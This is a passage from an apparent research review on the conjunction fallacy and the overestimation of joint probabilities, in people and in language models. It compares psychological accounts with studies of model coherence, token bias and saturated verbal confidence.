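| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | Undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | Undergraduates | 56% |
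| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | Graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The effect depends on the description of Linda. When people were told only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combined statement below its parts. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging *representativeness*, meaning how well Linda matched their picture of each kind of person. The description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller. Average rankings by probability and by resemblance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

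### Runs of likely events

*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) studied the second error by offering people bets. One bet paid if a marble drawn from a bag with 50% red marbles was red. Another paid if seven marbles drawn from a bag with 90% red marbles were all red, with each marble put back before the next draw. The chance of seven reds is 0.9^7, or 0.48, so the single draw is slightly better. A significant majority chose the seven draws.

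They need not have committed the conjunction fallacy. Someone who puts the chance of seven reds at 0.60 has a good reason to take that bet, and 0.60 is still well below the 0.90 chance of one red. But 0.60 is too high. The draws are independent by design, so the chance of seven reds is exactly 0.90 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 0.48. Multiplying the chances may not give the right answer for the requirements of a writing task, which may not be independent.

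In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for numerical estimates, which show the size of the error in a way that a choice between bets doesn't. In most versions, participants saw three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three would stop on black. When each spinner had a 0.50 chance, the average estimate was 0.34, while the true probability was 0.125. When each had a 0.25 chance, the average estimate was 0.13 and the true probability was 0.016. At 0.125 each, the figures were 0.08 and 0.002. The same people judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of the error came from combining the probabilities.

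Other participants did the task in reverse, colouring in three blank spinners to produce a given joint chance. To get 25%, they coloured about 40% of each spinner, which gives a joint chance of only 6%. Someone who set quality standards for the parts of a project this way would set them far too low to meet the overall target.

Tversky and Kahneman applied Bar-Hillel's result to planning in 1974. Developing a new product, for example, requires every step in a series to succeed. Even if each step is very likely to succeed, it may be improbable that all of them will, so people who overestimate that chance will be too optimistic that the plan will work or finish on time. The same bias leads people to underestimate the risk that at least one part of a complex system will fail, because they overestimate the chance that every part will work. Fischhoff also found that people greatly underestimated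 the chance of at least one event happening. Participants gave a 0.67 chance that at least one of twelve spinners would stop on black, when their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 0.996.

A list of ten requirements is more like Bar-Hillel's seven draws than the Linda problem. In both the list and the draws, each part is likely, and the hard part is working out how far the probability falls as parts are added. The Linda problem has only two parts, one of which seems unlikely, and it tests whether people rank two statements correctly by probability. A person could correctly judge every list less likely to be met in full than any single requirement on it, and still be far too confident about the long lists.

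The two errors overlap. In Fischhoff's experiments with twelve sets of three events, 78% of participants at least once rated a set as more likely than its least likely member. Avoiding this error is a minimal standard, and even the people who mostly met it overestimated the smallest probabilities.

### What the explanations predict for longer lists

If people judge probability by representativeness, an added detail raises their estimate when it fits the picture and lowers it when it doesn't, so the number of parts has no fixed effect. Tversky and Kahneman showed such an increase with 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension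 of relations, averaging 0.47%. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the longer story easier to believe. By this account, a plan could seem more likely to succeed as its author adds steps that lead naturally to one another. The account applies less clearly to requirements such as a ban on commas and a limit on length, which don't form a story.

Tversky and Kahneman explained Bar-Hillel's bets as *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have to hand and adjust it too little. In one demonstration, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. The median was 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, so a lower start led to a lower answer. When people judge the chance that several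 likely events will all happen, they start from the probability of a single event. Their estimates should therefore fall as events are added, but too slowly.

People may instead average the probabilities of the parts. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version for two events that gives the less likely one a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. For probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95, this average is 0.67, while the product is 0.57. An average of unequal numbers is always above the lowest, so people who average commit the conjunction fallacy whenever the probabilities differ. If all the parts are equally likely, the average stays the same however many there are.

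The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people reason correctly but with random noise. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) summarise this account in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*: people hold coherent probabilities, but noise distorts the judgements they express. In the simplest form, a person counts remembered cases and misreads each with probability d, so that the average estimate of a probability p is

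(1 − 2d) × p + d.

Noise therefore pulls every estimate towards one half. It can also produce the conjunction fallacy, because when the true probabilities of A and of "A and B" are close, random variation will often make the estimate for "A and B" the higher of the two. As parts are added, the average estimate falls at nearly the right rate until the true probability is small, and then levels off at d.

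The table compares these rules when the requirements are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of being met. The anchoring column shows the estimates if people move half the distance from 0.95 to the correct answer, and the noise column shows them if people misread 10% of cases.

| Requirements | Correct | Averaging | Anchoring | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
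| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

People who average the probabilities of the requirements don't lower their estimate as requirements are added, and people who anchor lower it too little. Noise makes the estimate for ten requirements slightly too low, and it causes overestimation only when the true probability is below one half.

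Fischhoff's three average estimates fit anchoring best. Moving half the distance from the single probability to the product would give 0.31, 0.13 and 0.06, and participants gave 0.34, 0.13 and 0.08. Pure averaging would give 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, which are all too high. To match the same estimates with noise, people would have to misread 29% of cases for the first set, 12% for the second and 8% for the third, and it is not obvious why the rate should vary so much. Noise also has trouble with Bar-Hillel's bets. It moves 0.48 closer to one half but never past it, so it gives no reason for a majority to prefer seven draws to an even chance. (Costello and Watts were mainly concerned with probabilities that people estimate from memory, so bags and spinners may not be a fair test.)

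Costello and Watts base their own evidence on a sum in which the noise cancels. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero, and if all four estimates carry the same noise, it should also be zero on average for people's judgements. They found that it was close to zero. However, taking a weighted average of the two probabilities can give the same result. If people put a weight of 0.8 on the less likely event for "and", and 0.8 on the more likely event for "or", the two estimates add up to P(A) + P(B), so the sum is again zero. The finding is therefore good evidence that people's judgements are orderly, but it doesn't show that people multiply probabilities.

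Group averages also can't show on their own that people anchored. If half of a group averaged the probabilities of the parts and the other half multiplied them, the group's mean would lie halfway between the two answers, just as if everyone had anchored. Telling these cases apart requires looking at individuals, as Nilsson and colleagues did. Their participants learned the proportions of coloured marbles in several boxes by watching samples, then estimated the chance of particular draws from two boxes at once. Of the 21 participants who had to work from memory, 18 gave estimates that averaging predicted better than multiplication did.

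Another twenty participants could see their own estimates for the separate boxes while they judged the pairs. By the final round, eight of them committed the conjunction fallacy in fewer than 10% of trials and six in more than 90%. Those six were the most consistent from one round to the next, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their estimates. Random errors should have made their estimates inconsistent, so these six were probably following an incorrect rule.

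Fischhoff's participants also fell into groups, though less clearly. About 45% broke the conjunction rule at most twice in twelve sets, while 27% broke it at least ten times. Neither group's estimates matched simple multiplication or averaging. For three spinners at 0.125, the first group's average estimate was about 0.02, ten times the correct figure, and the second group's was 0.17, higher than the 0.125 that averaging would give. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) likewise concludes that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimation.

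With ten requirements, some people would most likely lower their estimates too little, and others would hardly lower them at all. This is an extrapolation, because Nilsson and colleagues used pairs of events and Fischhoff used sets of three.

### Whether the fallacy is an error

Some psychologists deny that people in the Linda experiments made a mistake. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible" and "believable", and that only some of them obey the rules of probability. People who have read a description of Linda may reasonably assume that it matters to the answer. It hardly matters if "probable" refers to the number of women like Linda who are bank tellers, so they pick a meaning that makes the description relevant. "And" is also ambiguous, and when "Linda is a bank teller" appears next to "Linda is a bank teller and is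 active in the feminist movement", the first statement can suggest that she is not a feminist. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), Gigerenzer argues more broadly that mental shortcuts work well in the settings they suit, and that many supposed biases come from using them elsewhere.

Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated much of this. They agreed that "feminist bank teller" could be the better answer to a question about what Linda is up to these days, since it is more informative. But they also ran several checks for misreading:

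- They asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by the probability that they would be *among* those a patient had. On average, 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical one alone. Of 62 who were asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they had not taken it to be the only one.
- They asked people to predict a Wimbledon final with Björn Borg, and 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". A separate group, who marked which possible matches fitted each statement, nearly all read "but" and the plain statement in the standard way.
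- They offered $25 for picking a sequence that then came up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer one can only appear if the shorter one does, yet 65% chose it. The task used neither "probable" nor "and".

The die problem is the hardest of these for the critics to explain, because the participants only had to choose the bet more likely to win. Misreading probably accounts for some of the wrong answers about Linda. The share of people who answered wrongly fell from 82% to 57% when the statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", although the new wording may also have made the logic easier to see.

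Much of the later dispute was about whether people reason better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of the adult men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions were about how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. Gigerenzer took results like this as evidence that people reason well about frequencies and badly only about the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky replied that judgements of frequency also show large biases, and that they had themselves reported the benefit of frequency wording.

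Both sides expect the error rate to fall, but for different reasons. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals helps people see that one group contains the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable". The health survey seems to support the first explanation. "What percentage of the men" asks about frequency and has no obvious second meaning, but most students still got it wrong. These students were not just estimating the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, because a new group asked for that percentage gave 59% on average, compared with 45% from the students who had made the error.

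The argument has continued, with Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) defending the critics' side in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. This dispute has little bearing on overestimation, though, because a bet on seven red marbles has one clear meaning, and so does the chance that three spinners all stop on black.

### What reduces the errors

Asking people about the parts first helped nearly as much as frequency wording. When students in the health survey also estimated the percentage of men over 55 before judging the combination, errors fell from 65% to 31%. When the question also used frequency wording, they fell to 11%. Frequencies seem to reduce overestimation as well, since Beyth-Marom found that people gave lower estimates for conjunctions when they judged them as frequencies rather than probabilities.

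Money had mixed effects. When people chose between bets about Linda, 56% erred, compared with 85% when they chose the more probable statement. But the $10 prize was hypothetical, so the benefit must have come from thinking about when each bet would pay. In the die problem, half the participants played for real money, and 65% of them erred, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the prize. Nilsson and colleagues paid for accurate estimates and still found substantial overestimation.

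Explaining the rule had uneven results. Tversky and Kahneman showed people one argument for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer, and asked which was better. In the die problem 76% picked the correct argument, but in the Linda problem 65% picked the wrong one. When 24 physicians discussed their own errors, they did not defend them and most seemed dismayed, but that shows only that people can recognise the mistake afterwards. *Verbal and Behavioral Learning in a Probability Compounding Task* (2003) gave people practice with simple and compound lotteries, and varying amounts of information about how probabilities combine. Their statements about the lotteries improved with more information, but their choices did not.

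Knowing the parts better is not enough to correct this overconfidence either. In the first experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, a second round of samples made people's estimates for single boxes more accurate. People also got better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, with the correlation between estimated and true values rising from 0.41 to 0.62. But their estimates for pairs were still too high by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.18 before.

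Showing people their own estimates for the separate boxes helped more. In the second experiment, people who could see those estimates overestimated pairs by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for those who relied on memory. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that seeing the estimates made it easier for people to multiply, which takes more working memory than averaging. Even so, for half of the people who saw their estimates, averaging predicted their answers better than multiplication did.

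## How language models judge the probability of joint events

Most tests of joint probability in language models use questions from psychology about the weather, elections or a stranger's occupation. Nobody knows the true probability that a stranger described in a question is a bank teller, for example, so researchers check whether the model's answers break the rules of probability. Models in 2023 often broke these rules. Models in 2026 do so much less often, but one went from always right to always wrong when researchers edited the question. Nearly all the tests involve only two events, so they provide little evidence of how far a model's estimate would fall with ten.

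### Sums that should equal zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest were mostly political or economic, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the researchers asked separately for the probability of A, of B, of both, of each without the other, and of at least one. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of these, the first of which Costello and Watts had used with people, are

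P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The table uses invented numbers to show how they work. The probabilities in the middle column are coherent. In the last column, each probability has moved a fifth of the way towards one half, so p becomes 0.8p + 0.1.

| Event | Coherent | Pulled towards one half |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
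| Rain and cold | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Cold without rain | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Rain or cold | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With the coherent numbers, both sums are zero. With the answers in the last column, which each include an extra 0.1, the first sum is still zero (0.50 + 0.42 − 0.30 − 0.62), but the second is 0.10 (0.50 + 0.22 − 0.62). The extras cancel in the first sum because it adds two answers and subtracts two, while the second adds two and subtracts only one, leaving 0.1.

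All four models showed this pattern, as people do. Their answers came close to zero on sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, differed from zero on sums with one more added term than subtracted, and differed by about twice as much on sums with two more. The larger model in each family had smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

Two accounts of human judgement predict exactly this. One is the noise account, in which a person misreads some of the cases that come to mind. The other, the *Bayesian sampler*, holds that a person imagines a few cases and blends them with a prior expectation that the event could go either way. With N imagined cases, and a prior worth β cases on each side, the average estimate is

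(N × p + β) / (N + 2β).

Sampling eight cases with a β of 1 gives 0.8p + 0.1, and misreading one case in ten gives the same result, so we can't use the sums to distinguish the two accounts. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but they offer this as a conjecture.

The first sum is a weak test on its own, because a model that answered 0.90 to every question would pass it perfectly. The same model would score 0.90 on the second sum.

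### Recognising the Linda problem

The Linda problem appears in so many books and articles that a model may have learned the answer along with the name. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked for this by writing pairs of questions with the same logic and a few different words. They counted the pairs in which a model got only one version right. If a model applies the rule and sometimes slips, its slips should fall equally on both versions. If they fall mainly on one version, the words are affecting the answer, which the researchers call *token bias*. They made changes like these:

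- They put a worked example before the question, using either the original Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob.
- They described Kai, a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The longer option said that Kai was a law enforcement worker and either took part in cultural preservation organisations or was learning the ukulele.
- They asked whether it was more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour would flop, or that it would flop but she would eventually sell over a million tickets. In the other version, the singer was called Lauren.

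Jiang and colleagues concluded that most of the models they tested relied heavily on superficial patterns. In one case they present, GPT-4 answered correctly after seeing the Linda example but wrongly after seeing the Bob example.

The change from Linda to Bob is the clearest evidence of recognition, since it alters no probability. The Taylor Swift question is harder to interpret. Swift is almost certain to sell a million tickets, so the two options are almost equally probable, and a small error in either estimate could reverse their order. An unknown Lauren is very unlikely to sell that many, so the gap between the options is wide. A model that estimated each option separately, with slight errors, would therefore do worse on the Swift version even if it recognised nothing. Such a model would also not be applying the conjunction rule, which gives the answer without any estimates.

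Another approach is to hide the suggestive words. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer errors on a modified Linda task after the trigger words were hashed, or replaced with meaningless strings. Hashing removes the stereotype without changing the logic of the task, so the drop suggests that the stereotype caused some of the errors.

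A model could also pass every Linda-type question by always choosing the shorter statement. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version in which that habit fails. Linda is explicitly described as active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The second is certain, so the familiar answer, "bank teller", is wrong. The paper gives the response of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium", one of its terms for answers corrupted by the original puzzle.

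### GPT-5 and 553 people

Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 a questionnaire that people had answered shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. The questionnaire asks for 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Biden wins Ohio, or that Biden wins both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, telling it to answer as a person of that participant's age, gender, education and home state. To imitate human memory, they let it see only its last seven answers.

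| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of "A and B" that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that put "A and B" above both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the sum for the two candidates in one state, which should be 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for the four possible results in two states, which should be 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

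GPT-5 could almost certainly state the conjunction rule if asked, but it broke the rule in nearly a fifth of its judgements. It broke the rule less often, in 12.9% of judgements, when asked about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, so knowledge of the 2020 result doesn't explain why it did better than people.

Almost all of GPT-5's violations were *single fallacies*, in which it rated "A and B" as more probable than one of its parts but not the other. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5's errors differ in kind from people's. They compare GPT-5's errors to an early quantum model of judgement, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. That model rules out *double fallacies*, in which "A and B" is rated more probable than either part.

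Small, ordinary errors would produce the same result. The study's average figures imply that GPT-5 gave Trump about a 91% chance in Missouri and 30% in Michigan. If Trump won Michigan, he would almost certainly win Missouri too, so his chance of winning both should be just under 30%. An answer of 32% would be a single fallacy, but a double fallacy would require an answer above 91%.

The researchers also found that GPT-5 runs with more conjunction fallacies had more disjunction fallacies, in which "A or B" is judged less probable than A alone or B alone. The correlation was 0.97 for GPT-5 and 0.03 for people, and they suggest that a single mechanism causes both errors in GPT-5. Arithmetic alone may explain the correlation. If GPT-5 gives 91% for Missouri, 30% for the other state and 32% for both, and its answers otherwise follow the addition rule, it will give 30 + 91 − 32 = 89% for at least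 one state. That is 2 points below its figure for Missouri alone, so a single 2-point error produces both fallacies.

The set-up also contributed to the near-perfect sums for single states. The six single-state questions came first, so GPT-5's figure for Biden in Ohio was still in its context when it gave one for Trump in Ohio. The context held only the last seven answers, so GPT-5 judged most of the combinations without the single-state figures. The researchers didn't vary the number of answers kept, so the study can't show how much this mattered.

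### Jev and the edited question

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, takes a written situation and a question and returns probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on them directly. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it the classic conjunction problem and an edited version, 500 times each, with the options in both orders. Jev chose the correct option every time on the original and the wrong one every time on the edited version. The average probability it gave its chosen option was similar in both cases, roughly 90% for the original and 97% for the edited version.

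In both the original and edited versions of the problem, one option is that a person has a certain occupation, and the other is that the same person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. The shorter option is therefore still correct, and Jev's 500 answers to the edited version are errors. The paper doesn't print the edited wording, so a reader can't tell whether the name, the description, the occupation or the phrasing made the difference.

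Repeating one question 500 times also reveals little about how a model answers other questions. The 30 further scenarios that Imperatrice and colleagues wrote are more informative because they differ in subject, wording, language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses, but it wasn't guessing, since it answered eleven scenarios correctly every time and nine wrongly every time. In two others, its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first.

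Jev's 97% is the probability that the longer option is the better answer, not the probability that the person has the job and belongs to the group. The figures for the two options add up to 100% by design. The test shows that Jev put the two statements in the wrong order, but not how far it overestimated the probability of the combination.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels and asked for the probability of each label separately, though they didn't ask about conjunctions. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.14. A pull towards one half could explain this, since changing each probability p to 0.72p + 0.14 gives a total of 1.14. But the same formula gives a total of 1 for a statement and its negation, and Jev's answers for those pairs averaged 1.05. The errors were also about five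 times as large as random variation between repeats would produce. So neither account from the older studies fully describes Jev.

### Numbers instead of choices

A choice between two statements can reveal a conjunction fallacy, but detecting conjunctive overestimation requires numerical probabilities. Jhang collected these from recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One item describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds, and asks for the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini (at its high reasoning setting) on average rated such combinations as less probable than their less likely part, even when Jhang asked about each statement in a separate call. In *OptimismBench*, the rate of violations depended partly on the language. Claude Haiku 4.5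 broke the conjunction rule on 5% of items in English and 15% in Chinese.

In Jhang's test, asking for all the probabilities in one call lowered the probability given to the combination, relative to its less likely part, by only 2.3 to 3.4 points. But obeying the rule doesn't show that 2% is accurate, because nobody knows the right figure for Tomasz.

Models do very well when the question supplies the probabilities. Another of Jhang's experiments used problems such as one in which 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. When asked for a single figure, the models were nearly perfect on these problems, so they would probably also get Bar-Hillel's seven draws from a bag right. For Tomasz, and for most questions about the world, a model has to come up with the probabilities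 itself before combining them.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes the same kind of overestimation, expressed in words. If Savir will probably be at the party and Ashwin will probably be there, it doesn't follow that both will probably be there. For example, if each has an independent 60% chance of attending, the chance that both attend is 36%.

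The results reflect the wording of the question more than the model's understanding of probability. With little or no reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 87% of the time when asked whether such an invalid conclusion was true, and 25% of the time when asked whether it was false. These figures also cover two other invalid inferences, such as going from "might" to "probably". A model that tends to answer no would show the same pattern, so a correct no is weak evidence that a model understands how probabilities combine.

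### Three or more events

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested combinations of more than two events. They showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that future returns would fall in certain ranges. Some questions covered as many as four days at once, using "all of the following" to specify a particular pattern of rises and falls. The researchers measured incoherence by the largest profit, per dollar staked, that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities.

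On questions about a single day, the fifteen models' profit, which is higher when answers are less coherent, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers tested joint events only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Its answers became less coherent when they added questions that linked different days or different stocks. With the number of questions held fixed, sets whose answers had to add up across two days still gave a profit 0.002 higher than sets with looser links, so having more questions to get wrong was not the only cause.

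Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repeats. Asking the questions separately seems to matter more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that a model can't keep related forecasts consistent when each comes from a separate query. It gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these is wrong, since any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, but this doesn't show which. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all fourteen single-day questions in one query, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. They didn't report the same test for events spanning several days.

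GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt included how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when the prompt instead required it to count the returns in each range itself and adjust the proportions using its own judgement.

Guaranteed profit is also a poor measure of overestimation when the joint probabilities are small. Four days of rises and falls can form sixteen patterns, with an average probability of 0.0625. If a model gave each pattern 0.01 too much, it would overestimate them by 16% on average, and their total would be 1.16. The guaranteed profit from betting against all sixteen would be only 0.01, because the trader must spread each dollar over sixteen bets. A profit of 0.01 could equally come from estimates that were too low, so the measure doesn't show whether a model's probabilities fall too slowly as days are added.

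## Whether a model's confidence in a whole agrees with its confidence in the parts

Matta and colleagues applied the product rule to a model's confidence in its own answers. This is closer to the case of a blog post with ten requirements than questions about the weather or elections are. Their questions had only two parts, but theirs is the most direct published test of whether confidence in a whole agrees with confidence in its parts.

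### Testing the product rule on two-step questions

The questions come from MuSiQue, a collection built from Wikipedia. One might ask for the mother of the director of a certain film, which requires knowing who directed it and who that person's mother is. The researchers also asked each step separately, supplying the correct director for the second. If the model's confidence is coherent, they argue, then

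confidence in the full answer = confidence in the correct director × confidence in the mother, given the director.

The researchers measured the absolute difference between the two sides and averaged it over the questions. They also counted how often the model was more confident in the full question than in the second step alone. The second step should be easier because its question names the director.

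The main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It answered each question sixteen times. The researchers measured verbal confidence, sampling-based confidence and *token-based confidence*, the probability the model assigned to the word "True" in a true-or-false check of the answer.

| | Verbal | Token-based | Sampling-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
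| More confident in the full question than in the second step | 4.9% | – | 31.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The last two rows come from 1,500 short factual questions. Their calibration error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight.

### How saturation passes the test

Verbal confidence has the smallest deviation from the product rule and the largest calibration error. Saturation explains both, because a model that reports 1.0 for the whole and for each part satisfies the product rule exactly, however often it is wrong. A model that reported 0.94 for everything would deviate by 0.056, slightly less than Qwen did. The calibration error of 0.778 on the factual questions is about what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was right 22% of the time.

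The scoring also makes saturation more likely, because Matta and colleagues took the highest confidence across the sixteen answers for the full question and for the second step. If a model claimed certainty in one answer out of ten, sixteen answers would include at least one such claim 81% of the time. The small deviation on two-step questions is therefore weak evidence of how much the model's individual statements vary.

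Token-based confidence also bunches up, but near both 0 and 1. It can be near 1 for the full question and near 0 for one of the steps, which gives a deviation of almost 1. An average deviation of 0.268 could mean that about a quarter of questions have deviations this large and the rest have almost none.

Saturation is easier to detect with longer lists. The table shows how far a model's confidence in the whole would be from the product of its confidences in the parts if it gave the same figure for every part and for the whole.

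| Confidence given every time | 2 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Even with twenty parts, though, such a model's confidence doesn't show the conjunction fallacy, because its confidence in the whole is no higher than its confidence in any part. The deviations in the table are errors only if the parts are independent or if each part's figure is conditional on meeting the earlier parts.

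Saturation is easy to detect when probabilities must add up to 1. When Qwen gave different answers to the same factual question, its verbal confidences in those answers added up to about 6 on average, though at most one of the answers could be right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models judged all four options of multiple-choice questions. Their total confidence ranged from roughly 1.98 to 3.15, depending on the measure, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and from 1.35 to 2.43 when they were presented as a user's. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, did better but was still incoherent. When Li and colleagues asked it about statements and their negations, the sum of the two stated probabilities was off from 1 by 0.122 on average.

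### How common saturation is

Saturation was already reported in 2023, when *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* found that most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. The paper suggested that models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

The most detailed measurements are of small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with three to nine billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the models' stated confidences were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model Apple ships on its devices stated an average confidence of 98.8, and that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better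 than chance (AUROC 0.47).

Cacioli argues that rescaling cannot correct such figures. If a model reports a confidence of 99 for both an easy question and a hard one, any formula that converts 99 into something more realistic will give the same result for both. The same would be true of a task with ten requirements and a task with one.

Models with saturated confidence figures may still have the information. In Cacioli's data, confidence averaged across the models was somewhat lower on harder questions (a correlation of 0.50). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that both stated and token-based confidence lose some of the information about confidence that a model's internal activity contains.

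*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The components are much the same across datasets, and adjusting only the top ten makes the model much better calibrated. If these components also produce the model's confidence in meeting a whole list of requirements, lengthening the list may barely change that confidence.

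Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. This held for four ordinary models and four reasoning models. Readiness to commit need not obey the product rule, so a model could be as ready to commit to a whole answer as to each of its parts.

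Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, so it doesn't show how saturated the confidence of the strongest current models is. In Jhang's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% for a truck-driving birdwatcher, which shows that current models can use the low end of the scale. But those questions were about a stranger, and a model may rate its own work differently.

### How much of the deviation is incoherence

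Sampling-based confidence doesn't saturate in this way, so its deviation of 0.257 looks like better evidence of incoherence. Matta and colleagues attribute this deviation, and the 31% of questions on which confidence rose with difficulty, to failures in the model. Some of these results may instead come from the design of the test.

The main problem is that the product uses the correct answer to the first step, even if the model gives another answer a higher probability. Suppose Jones directed the film, but the model gives 80% to Smith and 20% to Jones. Its confidence is 90% for Smith's mother and 50% for Jones's mother. Its best answer to the full question is Smith's mother, with a confidence of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The test instead multiplies its confidence in Jones by its confidence in Jones's mother and gets 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, a deviation of 0.62. The model also counts as more confident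 in the full question (0.72) than in the second step (0.50). These results don't show that its probabilities are incoherent. They arise because the model is wrong about the director and the test replaces Smith with Jones, whose mother it is less confident about.

The published averages don't separate such cases from real incoherence. One remedy would be to test only questions where the model's top answer to the first step is correct. Another would be to supply the model's own answer to the first step when asking the second, which would test coherence without an answer key.

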